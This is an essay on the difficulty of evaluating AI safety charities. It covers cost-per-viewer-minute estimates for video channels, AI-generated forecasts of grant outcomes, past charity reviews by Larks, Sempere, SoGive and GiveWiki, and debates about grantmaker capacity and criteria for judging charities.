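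Besides scoring how well a message matches the donor's values, they weight each video by its audience and by how well it gets an important message across. For the audience weight, a randomly chosen person anywhere in the world counts as 1, most audiences should fall between 1 and 10, and an audience consisting only of the US president might count as a billion. The second weight compares the video with an average one by Robert Miles, one of the first AI safety YouTubers. A video gets 0.5 if a donor would trade two minutes of it for one minute of Miles's.

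In an invented example, a ten-minute video costs $30,000 to make and gets a million views. People watch a third of it on average, for a total of about 3.3 million minutes. Multiplying this by an audience weight of 4, a message weight of 0.5 and a values weight of 0.8 gives 5.3 million adjusted minutes. That is about 176 per dollar, within the 150 to 300 range of a good channel. For comparison, paying people the global average wage to watch would buy an estimated 10 unadjusted minutes per dollar, and a Super Bowl advertisement about 8.

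Costs were as contentious as quality. Abramovitch counts unpaid work at the creator's market rate, since otherwise a channel could improve its score by not paying anyone for a while. Trazzi, the video maker who recalculated his own score as 389 instead of 18, had counted only the four weeks covered by a grant, at $2,000 a week. Abramovitch replied that Trazzi had been posting for 13 weeks, which raises the cost from $8,000 to $26,000. That change alone would lower his score from 389 to about 120.

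Miles also said the study overstated his funding by a factor of 3.3 and missed most of the time people spent watching him, which was on another channel, Computerphile. If he is right on both points, his score was 12.5 to 14.8 times too low. Chen replied that the higher cost was meant to include the years when Miles funded himself.

The weights were judgments, since there was nowhere to look them up. Miles's audience got a 12, while the audience of Rational Animations, a channel with far more views, got a 4. Abramovitch had asked about 50 people to name AI safety creators, and everyone mentioned Miles first. Three said they worked in the field because of him. Trazzi thought Miles came first because he had been there the longest. Trazzi scored his own TikTok clips at 0.9 for getting the message across, then halved the score after Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, said he struggled to imagine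 anything on TikTok scoring that high. The new score may well be better, but it still rests on two people's impressions.

The choice of unit affects the ranking as much as the weights do. In the original study, AI Species and Cognitive Revolution had the best results. Dickens doubted that the hundredth minute someone watches does as much as the first, and recalculated the list by views per dollar. Trazzi's TikTok channel then came first with 217 views per dollar, compared with 36 for the runner-up. When Dickens combined views and minutes using a geometric mean, the same channel came fifth out of ten.

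A commenter called lilly raised the objection that seems to me most important. Viewer-minutes are more like the number of bed nets a charity hands out than the number of malaria cases it prevents. They only matter if viewers go on to do something, such as change careers or write to a politician. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which places articles about AI risk in newspapers, offered a count of changed minds instead. His group surveyed people before and after they saw its work and found that on average 22% had lastingly changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk. He multiplied this by the size of the audience to get about 1.8 million people, though he thinks his audience figures may be too high. Nobody knows how much changing 1.8 million minds reduces the risk, but it is closer to what a donor wants than viewer-minutes are.

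Abramovitch said that the study shouldn't cause large shifts in funding, and that it measured the average result of past spending, while donors need to know what the next dollar will do. Mox, a community space, used a number of this kind more loosely when it advertised a paid three-month fellowship for twenty new video creators, claiming that each dollar spent on AI safety videos yields about 120 viewer-minutes. Chen wrote in Manifund's newsletter, where he and Abramovitch also published their study, that Manifund might run such a fellowship at Mox.

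A figure based on established channels probably overstates what beginners will achieve. Another commenter pointed out that judging video-making as a whole requires including the channels that never found an audience.

### Forecasting whether anyone uses the work

FutureSearch's forecasts of whether outsiders will act on a project's work cover a much wider range of charities. *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* (August 2026) gives the results for all 18 proposals. FutureSearch sells the AI forecasting tool it used, so the study also advertises its product.

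The forecasts allow for the possibility that other funders may step in if the donor gives nothing. The forecaster also has to avoid treating a donation as evidence that a project is good. Careful donors mostly fund projects that would have done well anyway, so funded projects would tend to succeed more often even if the money did nothing. Running all 54 scenarios, with three funding levels for each proposal, cost $57.

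The table shows half of the results. The last column divides the gain by the size of the request.

| Project | Outcome by the end of 2028 | Full request | Probability with $0 | Probability with full request | Gain in points | Points per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 parliamentarians outside the US publicly back its campaign | $1 million | 39% | 70% | 31 | 3.1 |
| Evitable | Two national politicians or civil-society groups join or cite its campaigns | $1.49 million | 57% | 83% | 26 | 1.7 |
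| Token taxes | An official document or proceeding cites its policy memo | $370,000 | 41% | 62% | 21 | 5.7 |
| Understanding Trust | Two safety groups or researchers adopt its research | $144,000 | 22% | 33% | 11 | 7.6 |
| AI Safety Camp | Recognised safety groups or researchers adopt two of its outputs | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 10 | 20.0 |
| Transluce | Two AI companies or government institutes document using its tools | $1.96 million | 21% | 31% | 10 | 0.5 |
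| Forethought | Two official policy documents use its new research as a basis for action | $2.9 million | 12% | 21% | 9 | 0.3 |
| PauseAI US | Ten members of Congress sign its letter | $450,000 | 7% | 15% | 8 | 1.8 |
| Timaeus | Two outside groups or researchers use or extend its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 49% | 3 | 0.5 |

Of the 18 projects, ControlAI has the largest gain, at 31 points for $1 million. Per dollar, AI Safety Camp comes first by a wide margin, with 10 points for $50,000, and ControlAI is sixth. As FutureSearch acknowledges about its own table, neither order ranks the projects by worth. Getting 250 parliamentarians to back a campaign is a different achievement from getting two groups to adopt the results of a training camp.

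The gains also depend on the target FutureSearch chose. ControlAI already had about 120 to 130 supporters who met the criteria. With a target of 130, it would probably have succeeded with or without the donation, and with a target of 1,000, it would have failed either way, so the gain would have been close to zero in both cases. The donation would have added the same number of signatures whatever the target. FutureSearch's estimate of those added signatures is therefore more useful to a donor than the 31 points. It estimates that the first $250,000 would add 25 to 45 signatures, or one for every $5,600 to $10,000.

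Many of the probabilities are low because the criteria are strict. Companies may already use Transluce's tools in private, but only public documentation counts. According to FutureSearch's published rationales, Forethought advises staff at leading AI companies, but official documents rarely credit a think tank. AI Safety Camp gives newcomers a start in research, but its part-time projects rarely produce something that an established group will build on. If its main benefit is the careers it starts, the forecast doesn't measure that benefit. FutureSearch left out some proposals, including Mox and the video channel Doom Debates, because the question suited them so badly.

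The rationales can be more useful than the probabilities. Timaeus gains only three points from $589,000 because it has merged into Resolution, a new alignment non-profit that plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. A donor who relied on Timaeus's original funding proposal, from 2024, might not have known about the merger.

### Can anyone check the forecasts?

FutureSearch gave three of the proposals to an ordinary AI agent, Claude Code, with the same background and instructions. For Transluce, the two forecasts were close. With no donation, Claude gave 25% and FutureSearch's forecaster gave 21%. The forecasts differed more for ControlAI, where Claude gave 55% and the forecaster 39%, and for the GPAI Policy Lab, where Claude gave 28% and the forecaster 11%.

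These differences are about as large as the effects a donor wants to measure. FutureSearch's forecaster estimates that $250,000 would raise ControlAI's chance by 15 points, but the two forecasters disagree by 16 points about its chance with no donation. For the GPAI Policy Lab, they disagree by 17 points, and the estimated gain from the full $2.47 million is 16. The forecasters might still agree on what the money would change, since an error in the starting point can shift the estimates for all three funding levels equally. Readers can't check this because FutureSearch published only Claude's starting points.

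Each forecaster also missed something. Claude accepted ControlAI's own count of its supporters, which included people who didn't meet the criteria. FutureSearch's forecaster did not find, as Claude did, that the head of the GPAI Policy Lab sits on a scientific panel advising the European Union on its AI law.

FutureSearch says its forecaster has beaten all the leading off-the-shelf agents on thousands of other questions, but this is the company's own claim and concerns only the accuracy of ordinary forecasts. At the end of 2028, people will be able to check whether ControlAI has its 250 names, but only at the level of funding it actually received. If it gets the million dollars and succeeds, nobody will know whether it would have succeeded without the money. Good forecasts across many projects would be some reason to trust the estimated gains from funding, but a direct test would need something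 like a lottery to decide which of many similar projects get funded.

The forecaster never contacted the applicants. FutureSearch also warns that the forecaster gives too little weight to red flags that hardly affect the outcome being forecast. A charity could have serious management problems and still collect its signatures, so FutureSearch recommends further checks before anyone gives money.

### What the numbers are good for

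A donor can use rough estimates to work out what they would have to believe to prefer one charity to another. AI Safety Camp gains about six and a half times as many points per dollar as ControlAI, so ControlAI is the better choice only for someone who thinks that reaching 250 parliamentarians matters more than six and a half times as much as getting two camp projects adopted. Many people who think political support is the main obstacle would readily agree that it does, and they don't need to know how many microdooms either outcome is worth to decide.

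The same approach works for Larsen's law. With a benefit of one point and a possible harm of five, the project breaks even when the chance of backfiring is one in six. A donor who is sure the chance is below 5% doesn't need the exact figure. One who thinks it could be between 10% and 30% has reason to learn more about the bill before giving, and can ignore the odds of it passing until then.

Estimates can also reveal large differences between similar projects. Rational Animations had spent about $4.4 million on its videos, more than all the other channels combined, while 80,000 Hours spent $126,000 on the first big video for its channel AI in Context. A donor who rejects every weight in the study might still ask what the extra money buys. But a 20% difference between two channels is meaningless when one correction can change a score tenfold.

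Donors should be most suspicious of the top-ranked project. In a long list of noisy estimates, that project is often the one whose errors inflated its estimate the most, and the problem gets worse as the estimates get noisier. An estimate that a conference party produces research at $35 a year justifies checking how many guests changed their plans, but not spending $1 million on parties.

CEvans suggested that charities publish rough calculations showing why they think their work deserves funding. A charity would have an obvious reason to choose inputs that favor it. But it would also have to say what it thinks success looks like and how likely it is, and donors could then change the inputs they disagree with. CEvans expected only very well-informed donors to benefit much from this. Other donors would still need someone they trust to tell them which inputs are reasonable.

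## Who has tried to rate AI safety charities, and why has none become the standard?

Several people have tried to give donors that kind of guidance. Larks, an EA Forum user, made the longest-running attempt, reviewing the field every year from 2016 to 2021 alongside his job.

### Larks's yearly reviews

Larks compared his role to GiveWell's and to a stock analyst's. He read much of what each organisation had published over twelve months and compared it with the organisation's budget to get a rough sense of how much good research the money had bought. He also divided each group's cash and promised grants by its next annual budget to see how urgently it needed more money. The Centre for the Governance of AI, for example, had about $3.5 million at the end of 2021. It expected that to last two to three years and wasn't actively asking for donations.

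Larks's reviews gave many short, sometimes blunt verdicts on individual papers, but he never found a formula for turning those verdicts into a choice of charity. In one of the earlier reviews, he wrote that he had "once again failed to reduce charity selection to a science", so he relied on his own judgement of how productive each group was for its size.

After six years of reviewing individual organisations, he chose to give to a fund in 2021, the Long-Term Future Fund. He published his choice in a simple letter-substitution code so that readers could make up their minds first. Many of the groups he thought did the best research were companies or already had enough money for their plans, and others disclosed too little for him to judge. The fund's public disclosure was also weak that year, in his view, but he chose it partly because it had given him adequate information privately.

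Readers appreciated the reviews. A commenter on the first, *2016 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, called it enormously helpful with a decision they had just been debating. *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review* praised Larks for going beyond summaries to what it described as the much harder task of saying where individual donors might give. But when another user asked in Eevee's 2023 thread whether donors had acted on the reviews, Larks could say only that some had told him so, sometimes years later and usually without amounts. The highlight was a mention by DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, but Larks learned of it long afterwards and didn't know of anything Suleyman had done as a result.

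Larks stopped the series because it had become "a huge amount of somewhat painful work" and he couldn't tell how many people it helped. By 2021 he was spending more of his time collecting scattered information and less on analysis, and was looking for a research assistant. In the 2023 thread, Austin Chen of Manifund offered to pay him for past work or to commission reviews for 2022 and 2023. Two years later, Trazzi still described the series as having ended in 2021.

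Others have taken over parts of the job. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* maps the research but says that, unlike Larks, it isn't mainly trying to direct donations. It suggests that readers who want to give consider several funders and the training programme MATS. Michael Dickens does compare charities for donors. In *Where I am donating in 2024*, he named five top candidates, including PauseAI US and MIRI, and sorted the other groups by how much more money he would need before funding them. He listed the Center for AI Safety as good but not short of funds. Donors can learn a lot from his comparison, but he wrote it to explain his own giving.

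### Sempere and SoGive try numbers

Nuño Sempere's *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021) tested how far an evaluator could get with explicit estimates. He mostly left out groups that Larks already covered, so several of the organizations he evaluated work on related problems. One is the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to produce food if a nuclear war blocks out the sun.

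ALLFED's published model of its own impact gave a roughly 95% chance that the next dollar would do more good at ALLFED than in AI safety. Sempere replaced some inputs he disagreed with and got about 50%. He still thought the case for an organisation of this kind was fairly solid, and he liked having a model to disagree with. His remaining doubts were about ALLFED itself. Some of his colleagues had the impression that it wasn't particularly competent, and he got no answer when he asked for its budget and staff numbers.

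He read testimony to Congress by researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank that advises the US government. He found it thoughtful but couldn't tell whether it had affected policy. He was more enthusiastic about a group in the UK Parliament that promotes the interests of future generations. It spent only about $40,000 on one full-time employee in 2020. By its own account it had not yet changed any government policy, but he would have put it at the top of his list if it wanted to expand and had someone to hire.

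Sempere was harshest on the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre in Cambridge. He skimmed its researchers' past work and counted about 5 people whose priorities matched his, 4 he was unsure about, and 14 he considered unaligned or unproductive. Commenters called this "almost unfairly subjective", and he added their objection to the post.

He did not produce figures that donors could use to rank the organisations, and he warned against using the evaluations for real decisions. He also published his own error rates. An earlier review of 24 grants had two significant mistakes and about six minor ones, and a ranking of ten prize-winning forum posts had significant errors in at least three.

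SoGive, a charity evaluator that advises donors, also evaluated CSER, and Sempere hosts a public code repository for that evaluation. Few people seem to know about either evaluation. When Trazzi asked for public estimates in 2025, Dickens replied that nobody had made any. Dickens corrected himself after another commenter pointed to Sempere's 2021 post and Sempere added the SoGive repository. If Dickens, who had surveyed 77 organisations in the field, had forgotten these evaluations, ordinary donors were probably not relying on them.

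SoGive also tried to decide how cheaply a charity must reduce existential risk to deserve a recommendation. *Thresholds 1 what does good look like for longtermism* begins with six estimates of how many beings an extinction would destroy, which vary enormously. The threshold depends heavily on which estimate is used. For example, if only the 8 billion people alive today count, averting one microdoom saves 8,000 lives on average. At GiveWell's $4,000 per life, a charity would pass if it could avert a microdoom for less than $32 million. If a thousand times as many future people also count, the limit would be about $32 billion, and almost any charity that reduced the risk at all would pass.

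SoGive paid Sempere to review ways of setting such a threshold. He considered randomised trials impossible, and thought it "even more impossible" to use Shapley values, a method for dividing credit among everyone who contributed to a result. He posted the review on the EA Forum only years later, as *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026). He wrote then that he could no longer do this kind of work because he had lost the "youthful innocence" to think it worth the effort, given how funders behave.

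SoGive put more effort into individual advice. Ericson (2023), in *SoGive launches expanded advising and custom research service*, reported that some donors SoGive had surveyed were giving part of their budget to speculative projects and felt unsure about it. Giving What We Can's *SoGive's Top Recommendations* explains the case for personal advice, which is that other evaluators' lists depend on the evaluators' own moral assumptions, while SoGive starts from the donor's. Personal advice suits people who disagree about values, but it doesn't give everyone else a list to use or criticise.

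### GiveWiki scores the donors

To avoid judging charities directly, GiveWiki published a ranking in late 2023 based on the gifts of 220 donors to 88 projects, nearly all of them at least partly about AI safety. It took most of the data from public records of grants and donations, and 36 donors supplied their own.

GiveWiki first gave each donor a score for their track record, based on later evaluations of projects they had supported. It then gave each project a support score, which counted backing from high-scoring donors more heavily. Suppose one donor with a score of 10 supports a research group, and four donors with scores of 2 each support a campaign. If only donor scores counted, the research group would get 10 and the campaign 8, even though the campaign has four times as many supporters. The real formula also included other factors.

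GiveWiki's top three were FAR AI and the Alignment Research Center, which do technical research, and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, which works on international policy. But 22 projects scored between 186 and 213, and GiveWiki said the tenth-ranked project was probably hardly worse than the first.

This method could work well if some donors are better at spotting good projects, but someone still has to decide which past projects did well. For AI safety, that is nearly as hard as predicting which new ones will. The ranking also depended heavily on grants from large funders. GiveWiki admitted that its top three mainly showed what was popular with grantmakers in the effective altruism movement. A donor who followed the ranking would largely have copied those funders, and might have given to a project they were already willing to fund fully. GiveWiki had too little data on funding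 gaps to prevent this, and told donors to check that a project was still raising money.

GiveWiki said that more than 50 donors with a combined budget of over $700,000 (roughly $14,000 each) wanted to follow its recommendations. How much they gave on its advice is unclear. When people listed earlier attempts in Trazzi's thread two years later, nobody mentioned GiveWiki.

More recent efforts have been narrower or are still at an early stage. They include Manifund's study of YouTube channels, Lydia Nottingham's one-week attempt, and grantmaking.ai, which Chen said was looking for people to do this kind of analysis at scale. No evaluator of AI safety charities appears to have launched or closed since August 2026.

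### Who would pay for the advice?

In the 2023 thread, Ozzie Gooen, who develops tools for forecasting and evaluation, gave several reasons why nobody had built a lasting evaluator. Most of the money came from a handful of funders, while GiveWell mainly serves smaller donors. Capable people mostly preferred working at Open Philanthropy or in the field itself to starting an evaluator. He also knew of no large source of money for evaluation.

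GiveWiki's figures support his point about donors. Suppose an evaluator with two employees costs $300,000 a year and guides $700,000 of donations. The donors could have given that $300,000 to charities instead, so the advice has to make the $700,000 do about 43% more good to break even. If the evaluator guided $70 million, an improvement of less than half a percent would be enough. GiveWell guides far more than that, so it can afford a large research staff and still spend only a small part of the money on research.

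Another commenter, Jason, thought that at least the top fifth of longtermist organisations would probably get funding even without an evaluator. That matches what Larks found in 2021, when many of his favourite groups didn't need his money. But it fits mid-2023 poorly. *Alignment grantmaking is funding limited right now* reported that, within a month or two, grantmakers had gone from having money left over to having more good applications than they could fund. By 2026 the biggest funder was again complaining that it couldn't spend its money fast enough. To be useful during a shortage, an evaluator would have to survive the years when money is plentiful.

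The evidence is mixed on whether money was available for evaluation. Joel Becker wrote in Eevee's thread that he had taken early steps towards building an evaluator and that a lack of interest from funders had blocked him. A few hours later, Thomas Larsen, who made the microdoom estimates, invited people to apply to the Long-Term Future Fund for money to build one. Chen's offer to Larks and SoGive's payment to Sempere also show that some money was available. But Larsen was one guest manager speaking for himself, and payment for a report or two doesn't give someone a reason to leave a job.

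Larsen's offer also raises a question about independence. An evaluator that relied on grants from the Long-Term Future Fund would have to judge the fund's grantees, and perhaps the fund itself. It could still do honest work, but it would have an obvious reason to be lenient.

Larks's problem looks easier to solve. He put enormous effort into his reviews but could barely tell whether anyone used them. GiveWiki asked donors to register their gifts and tick a box if its ranking had influenced them. An evaluator that did this from the start would at least know how much money it had influenced. It could also hire people to collect financial accounts and publication lists, a task that took up much of Larks's time.

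### Candour and private information

People in AI safety often know and depend on each other. Chen wrote in Trazzi's thread that impressions of organisations spread by word of mouth, and that it takes thick skin to publish criticism in such a small field. Gooen also saw a lack of candid evaluation.

Larks is the clearest example. In his 2021 review, he worried that the field was quietly ignoring bad research. Several times he had learned only by chance that people he respected thought poorly of work he had admired. Even so, he said he would mostly keep to the field's "non-aggression convention", partly because he disliked conflict. He also had so many conflicts of interest that he told readers to assume he might have one with any organisation in the review. When a reader suggested marking each as mild or strong, Larks replied that he had tried this in a draft, but another ethical obligation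 made it hard to reveal even that a particular conflict existed.

Sempere was more willing to criticise, but readers couldn't check his count of unaligned researchers at CSER unless they shared his priorities, or the unnamed colleagues' doubts about ALLFED without knowing who those colleagues were. To criticise convincingly, an evaluator needs evidence it can publish, and the charities hold most of it.

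GiveWell can demand that evidence because its recommendation is worth a lot of money to a charity. Larks and Sempere had much less to offer. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute told Larks that it couldn't share financial information because the university had banned it from fundraising, and ALLFED didn't answer Sempere at all. An evaluator struggles to attract donors without information from charities, but charities have less reason to provide it until the evaluator has donors. An evaluator that offered its own grants could give charities a reason to answer its questions from the first year.

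The large funders have much of the information but little reason to publish it. Chen pointed out that Open Philanthropy and Longview would get their money whether or not they published their analyses, and that publishing exposed them to criticism. In the 2023 thread, a commenter, Elizabeth, guessed that Open Philanthropy avoided taking small donations because it would then have to defend grants that are almost impossible to justify in a way outsiders can follow. She had no inside knowledge, but both explanations fit a funder whose main donor already trusts it.

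Sometimes this information doesn't reach other funders. In 2026, Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving wrote that he knew specific things that made him pessimistic about some recent grantees of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He wondered whether its grantmakers would have made the same decisions with more time and context. Larks replied that telling the fund would be very useful. If one major funder may not know another's reasons for doubting a charity, a person giving $1,000 has very little chance of learning them.

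Another commenter, emre kaplan, offered an explanation he called somewhat cynical. Charity evaluators exist partly to challenge how people already give. In global health, GiveWell could steer donors away from popular but ineffective charities. In longtermism, people from the effective altruism movement already run the main funders, so they feel less need to change how money is given. That may explain a lack of enthusiasm for evaluation, though funders with similar backgrounds can also overlook the same problems.

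### Are there too few grantmakers?

Muehlhauser made his remark about the fund during a dispute over whether AI safety has enough people to evaluate grants. In his May 2026 post, he argued that only a tiny number of people could find and vet projects for the tens of billions of dollars waiting to be granted. He said that with one fewer grantmaker, Coefficient Giving would usually leave millions of dollars unspent for another year. Coefficient Giving had already closed one of its open calls for proposals because it lacked the staff to run it alongside its other work.

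The blogger Scott Alexander didn't see how this could be true when well-known organisations still needed money. He thought Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell could each use another $10 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already uses part-time grantmakers to support groups like these, and if that works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same. If it is too hard to do well, the fund may be causing harm and should stop.

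Julia Wise added that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year, though perhaps not at the level Alexander had in mind. Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave several reasons why a good group might still have a funding gap. The left-hand column of the table lists his reasons, and the other columns cover whether another grantmaker at Coefficient Giving or a public evaluator could help.

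| Why a good group may still need money | Would another grantmaker help? | Would a public evaluator help? |
|---|---|---|
| It wants a wider range of funders | No | Yes, by sending it other donors |
| More money would do some good, but less than Coefficient Giving requires | No | Only if other donors have different standards |
| It became able to use more money soon after its last grant | Yes | Yes, if the evaluator updates quickly |
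| It is waiting for staff to consider a renewal or a larger grant | Yes | Yes, if donors can act sooner |

He added that in some cases there may be no gap, because a large new grant has come through that outsiders haven't heard about. An evaluator could warn donors about that too. The table suggests that Muehlhauser and Alexander can both be right. A staff shortage explains some of the gaps but not all, and a public evaluator might help with several that more hiring at Coefficient Giving wouldn't address.

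Marcus Abramovitch, who worked on the YouTube study, disputed the shortage of grantmakers in a comment under lukeprog's post. Extrapolating from earlier counts, he estimated that about 1,400 people work full-time on AI safety, or 28 for each of the roughly 50 full-time grantmakers. If an average organisation has ten employees, each grantmaker is responsible for about three organisations. He thought they should be able to handle many more, especially as many grants are renewals and some of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and don't need grants.

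A Coefficient Giving grantmaker who posts as cb, speaking personally, replied that 1,400 was probably too low. More importantly, cb said, the ratio counts people who already work in the field, while much of a grantmaker's job is to bring in new ones. cb thought it would make more sense to count the people who could work on AI safety if funded, and added that renewals can also take time because grantmakers help organisations plan, hire and expand.

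Abramovitch wasn't convinced. He argued that if there were one grantmaker for every worker, everyone would agree that some of the grantmakers should do the work themselves. And if money is easier to find than good projects, perhaps talented grantmakers should run projects instead.

His ratio is a useful warning, but it can't settle the matter without knowing roughly how long a good grant takes. Muehlhauser said that most of the new staff time on his team would go into strategy and into finding founders for organisations that don't exist yet. This work takes far longer per dollar than answering applications, which, as far as he knows, is nearly all the Survival and Flourishing Fund does. Another commenter, Aaron Scher, therefore thought the main question was whether this more active grantmaking works. Muehlhauser reported strong success so far, but Scher had seen no evidence that would justify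 much confidence, and pointed out that almost everyone thinks their own team needs more people.

The hiring figures caused the most irritation. Muehlhauser had extended the deadline because of "insufficient applications". According to a rejection email that a commenter later posted, Coefficient Giving received more than 1,500 applications for a set of roles that also covered other global catastrophic risks. Alexander had already warned that he no longer urged suitable friends to apply for such jobs, because organisations plead for applicants and then reject nearly all of them.

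Coefficient Giving's staff said they weren't looking only for seniority. Muehlhauser named four colleagues who had joined his team early in their careers and directed large sums within 18 months. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker there, agreed that new graduates could do well but said many bright, committed applicants lacked other qualities the job needs. Experienced people were scarcer, partly because someone has to manage the newcomers. When a commenter asked why Coefficient Giving didn't hire the runner-up, Muehlhauser replied that it wouldn't lower its standard, since managers' time was also scarce. Others thought this was a weak reason to leave millions of dollars idle and suggested hiring more managers or accepting slightly weaker candidates.

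So enough people want to evaluate AI safety projects, but Coefficient Giving is willing to hire too few of them. Some of the rejected applicants might do well at a public evaluator, where each decision has lower stakes. A new grantmaker controls large sums that are hard to get back. If an evaluator publishes a bad estimate, readers can correct it before much money moves, as Trazzi did with the figures for his videos. Peter Slattery suggested a similar approach within grantmaking, in which more people would start with very small grants and those who did well would get larger budgets.

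### Which obstacles the new donors weaken

The Anthropic money is the strongest counter to Gooen's argument about the number of donors. One per cent of the roughly $70 billion in employees' pledged shares and company matching would be $700 million, a thousand times the budget of the donors who wanted to follow GiveWiki. Even if only a tenth of that were given to AI safety on an evaluator's advice, the cost of a small research team would hardly matter.

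The new donors could also fund the evaluator directly, so that it wouldn't depend on the funds whose grantees it judges. But they would have their own conflict of interest, because some AI safety charities campaign against Anthropic. Multi-year commitments from several unconnected donors would reduce that problem and might persuade good researchers to leave other jobs.

The new money may not make people more candid, because charities would have more to lose from a bad review and researchers would still hope to work with the people they criticise. An evaluator can offer its sources anonymity, but then readers can't check what those sources said.

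The large funders' reasons for not publishing their evaluations might weaken a little. Coefficient Giving now wants to advise donors who don't already know it, and publishing its reasoning could earn their trust, as it did for GiveWell. But it also promotes its access to private information as an advantage, and organisations might tell it less if they expected it to publish its evaluations. A list of which groups have funding gaps, and why, would reveal much less than full evaluations, and would answer the question that Alexander and Muehlhauser spent most of their exchange trying to settle.

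## What criteria have been proposed for judging these charities?

Even with a budget and cooperative charities, an evaluator would need criteria for judging them. Funders, forum users and a rejected applicant have suggested criteria, some for AI safety charities and some for longtermist charities in general. They disagree more about how much of the judgement to write down in advance than about what matters.

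### What the large funders publish

In mid-2025 Coefficient Giving, then still called Open Philanthropy, listed these key considerations for its AI governance grants:

- Theory of change: does the stated chain of steps from the work to its intended effect justify the proposed activities?
- Track record: has the applicant succeeded at similar projects?
- Strategic judgement: does the applicant make well-thought-out decisions under uncertainty?
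- Risks: does the applicant know what could go wrong and which dangers to deal with first?
- Cost-effectiveness: is the budget reasonable for the project's goals and planned activities?
- Scale: does the amount requested suit this particular fund?

"Cost-effectiveness" has a narrower meaning here than at GiveWell. A group can count as cost-effective for running twenty briefings for politicians at very low cost, even if no one has estimated how the briefings affect the risk of a catastrophe.

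A grantmaker who works through this list should notice an incoherent plan, a team with no relevant experience or an excessive budget. But Open Philanthropy said it judged applications "holistically" and gave no weights. An applicant couldn't tell whether a strong theory of change would make up for a short track record, and a donor couldn't use the list to choose between a good research group and a good lobbying group.

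Longview Philanthropy also publishes the questions it asks, again without saying which matter most. But it adds numerical predictions to the grants it recommends, so its donors can see which outcomes it expects and how likely it thinks they are. Scoring these predictions later would reveal any overconfidence. It's unclear whether Longview also makes predictions for the projects it rejects. If it doesn't, its record can't be used to identify good projects it missed.

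The Long-Term Future Fund judges applications by their average score. One fund manager investigates an application and scores it from -5 to +5, and other managers may add their own scores. The average has to pass a threshold, which was between 2.0 and 2.5 for most of the fund's history and later rose to 2.9. An average can hide a serious disagreement. Suppose three managers score one project 5, 4 and -1, and another project 3, 3 and 3. The first averages about 2.7 and misses the 2.9 threshold, while the second passes. The averages are close, even though one manager presumably thought the first project would do harm and another gave it the highest possible score.

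### Between rules of thumb and models

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, has tried to be more systematic in areas where good evidence is scarce. In Eevee's 2023 thread, Tom Barnes, who worked there, placed its longtermist work somewhere between rules of thumb and GiveWell's kind of modelling, depending on what was feasible in each case. CEvans had looked at the work briefly and thought it relied mainly on organisers' track records and broad reasoning about their plans. Barnes said that was mostly correct, though Founders Pledge didn't rely on those alone.

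A colleague who posts as jackva said that Founders Pledge had done much of this work on climate change and nuclear war. People know far less about these problems than about health programmes tested in randomised trials, but they usually agree on whether a given project helps or hurts. Another colleague, Christian Ruhl, had just published a report that used some of the same ideas to evaluate nuclear risk projects. Most of the work was at an early stage, and jackva said the quantified parts weren't ready to publish.

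In the same thread, David Mathers pointed out that a good enough atmospheric model could show whether the aftermath of a full nuclear exchange might kill everyone. A commenter called Jason replied that the chance of such an exchange would still be guesswork. Stuart Buck thought nobody was close to being able to say that an organisation had cut the risk of a climate catastrophe from 29.5% to 29.4%.

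Someone evaluating a nuclear risk charity can get evidence for one or two steps of the argument and has to guess the rest. AI safety has no counterpart to the atmospheric model, and people in the field often disagree about whether a project helps at all. Founders Pledge's approach would probably be much closer to rules of thumb if applied to AI safety.

### Charities that suit small donors

Tyler John, another commenter in the thread, wanted a platform where ordinary donors could give to charities that reduce existential risk. He proposed three conditions for the charities on it:

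- They can use at least $10 million a year and carry on reliably for years without outside pressure.
- They can set out a robust, well-quantified path from an extra dollar to a lower risk.
- Their returns are fairly steady, so that both a small donor and a large one can expect roughly the same good per dollar.

The platform could then show the results under different assumptions about values and extinction risk, in lives saved or in microdooms. It would also need a smaller unit for small donations, and John suggested the picodoom, a millionth of a microdoom. If a charity averts one microdoom for $10 million (an invented figure), a $100 donation averts 0.00001 microdooms, or ten picodooms.

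The condition about steady returns addresses a problem for small donors. Many young projects need enough money for one salary and can do little with half of it, so the effect of a $100 gift depends on whether other people give the rest. Donors to a large charity with steady returns don't have to find out whether others will give.

But the conditions may exclude nearly everything in AI safety. None of the nine funding requests set out earlier from FutureSearch's study reached $3 million. The requirement for a well-quantified path to lower risk is even harder to meet, because nobody has good evidence for that step. John guessed that some biosecurity projects would qualify. His one suggestion for AI safety was a crowdfunded cluster of computers for safety researchers, which he thought might be rather boring, and hard to model unless its users reported what they had achieved. These conditions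 are more useful for identifying charities that donors can safely leave alone than for finding the ones that do the most good.

### Criteria for donors who disagree

Since rankings depend heavily on a donor's worldview, Eevee suggested that an evaluator judge organisations only on qualities that donors with different worldviews could all value, such as good research and a healthy workplace culture. Donors would choose the problem, and the evaluator would tell them which organisations working on it were well run.

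Jason liked the idea of separate recommendations for each subfield, but asked how many subfields had an agreed standard for research quality. The difficulty was clear at a 2025 conference session, where Lydia Nottingham asked participants how they might estimate the cost-effectiveness of donations to AI safety. They spent an hour on questions such as which citations of a paper should count, and how academic citations compare with those in the popular press. Agreed answers would have helped them measure only how much attention a paper gets, and even a careful, widely cited paper can be about a method that will never make an advanced AI system safer.

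Workplace culture may be easier to judge, because an evaluator can interview former staff and check staff turnover. High turnover or repeated complaints could warn donors that an organisation is about to collapse, but a happy, stable team may still be doing useless work.

Another commenter, SiebeRozendal, thought an evaluator could be useful without ranking anything, because reasonably objective information would help donors, possible partners and people considering a job at a charity, and would give the charity some feedback. CEvans worried that if an evaluator went further, donors might anchor on its worldview without realising it, and causes that are easier to evaluate, such as climate change, might be favoured over AI safety.

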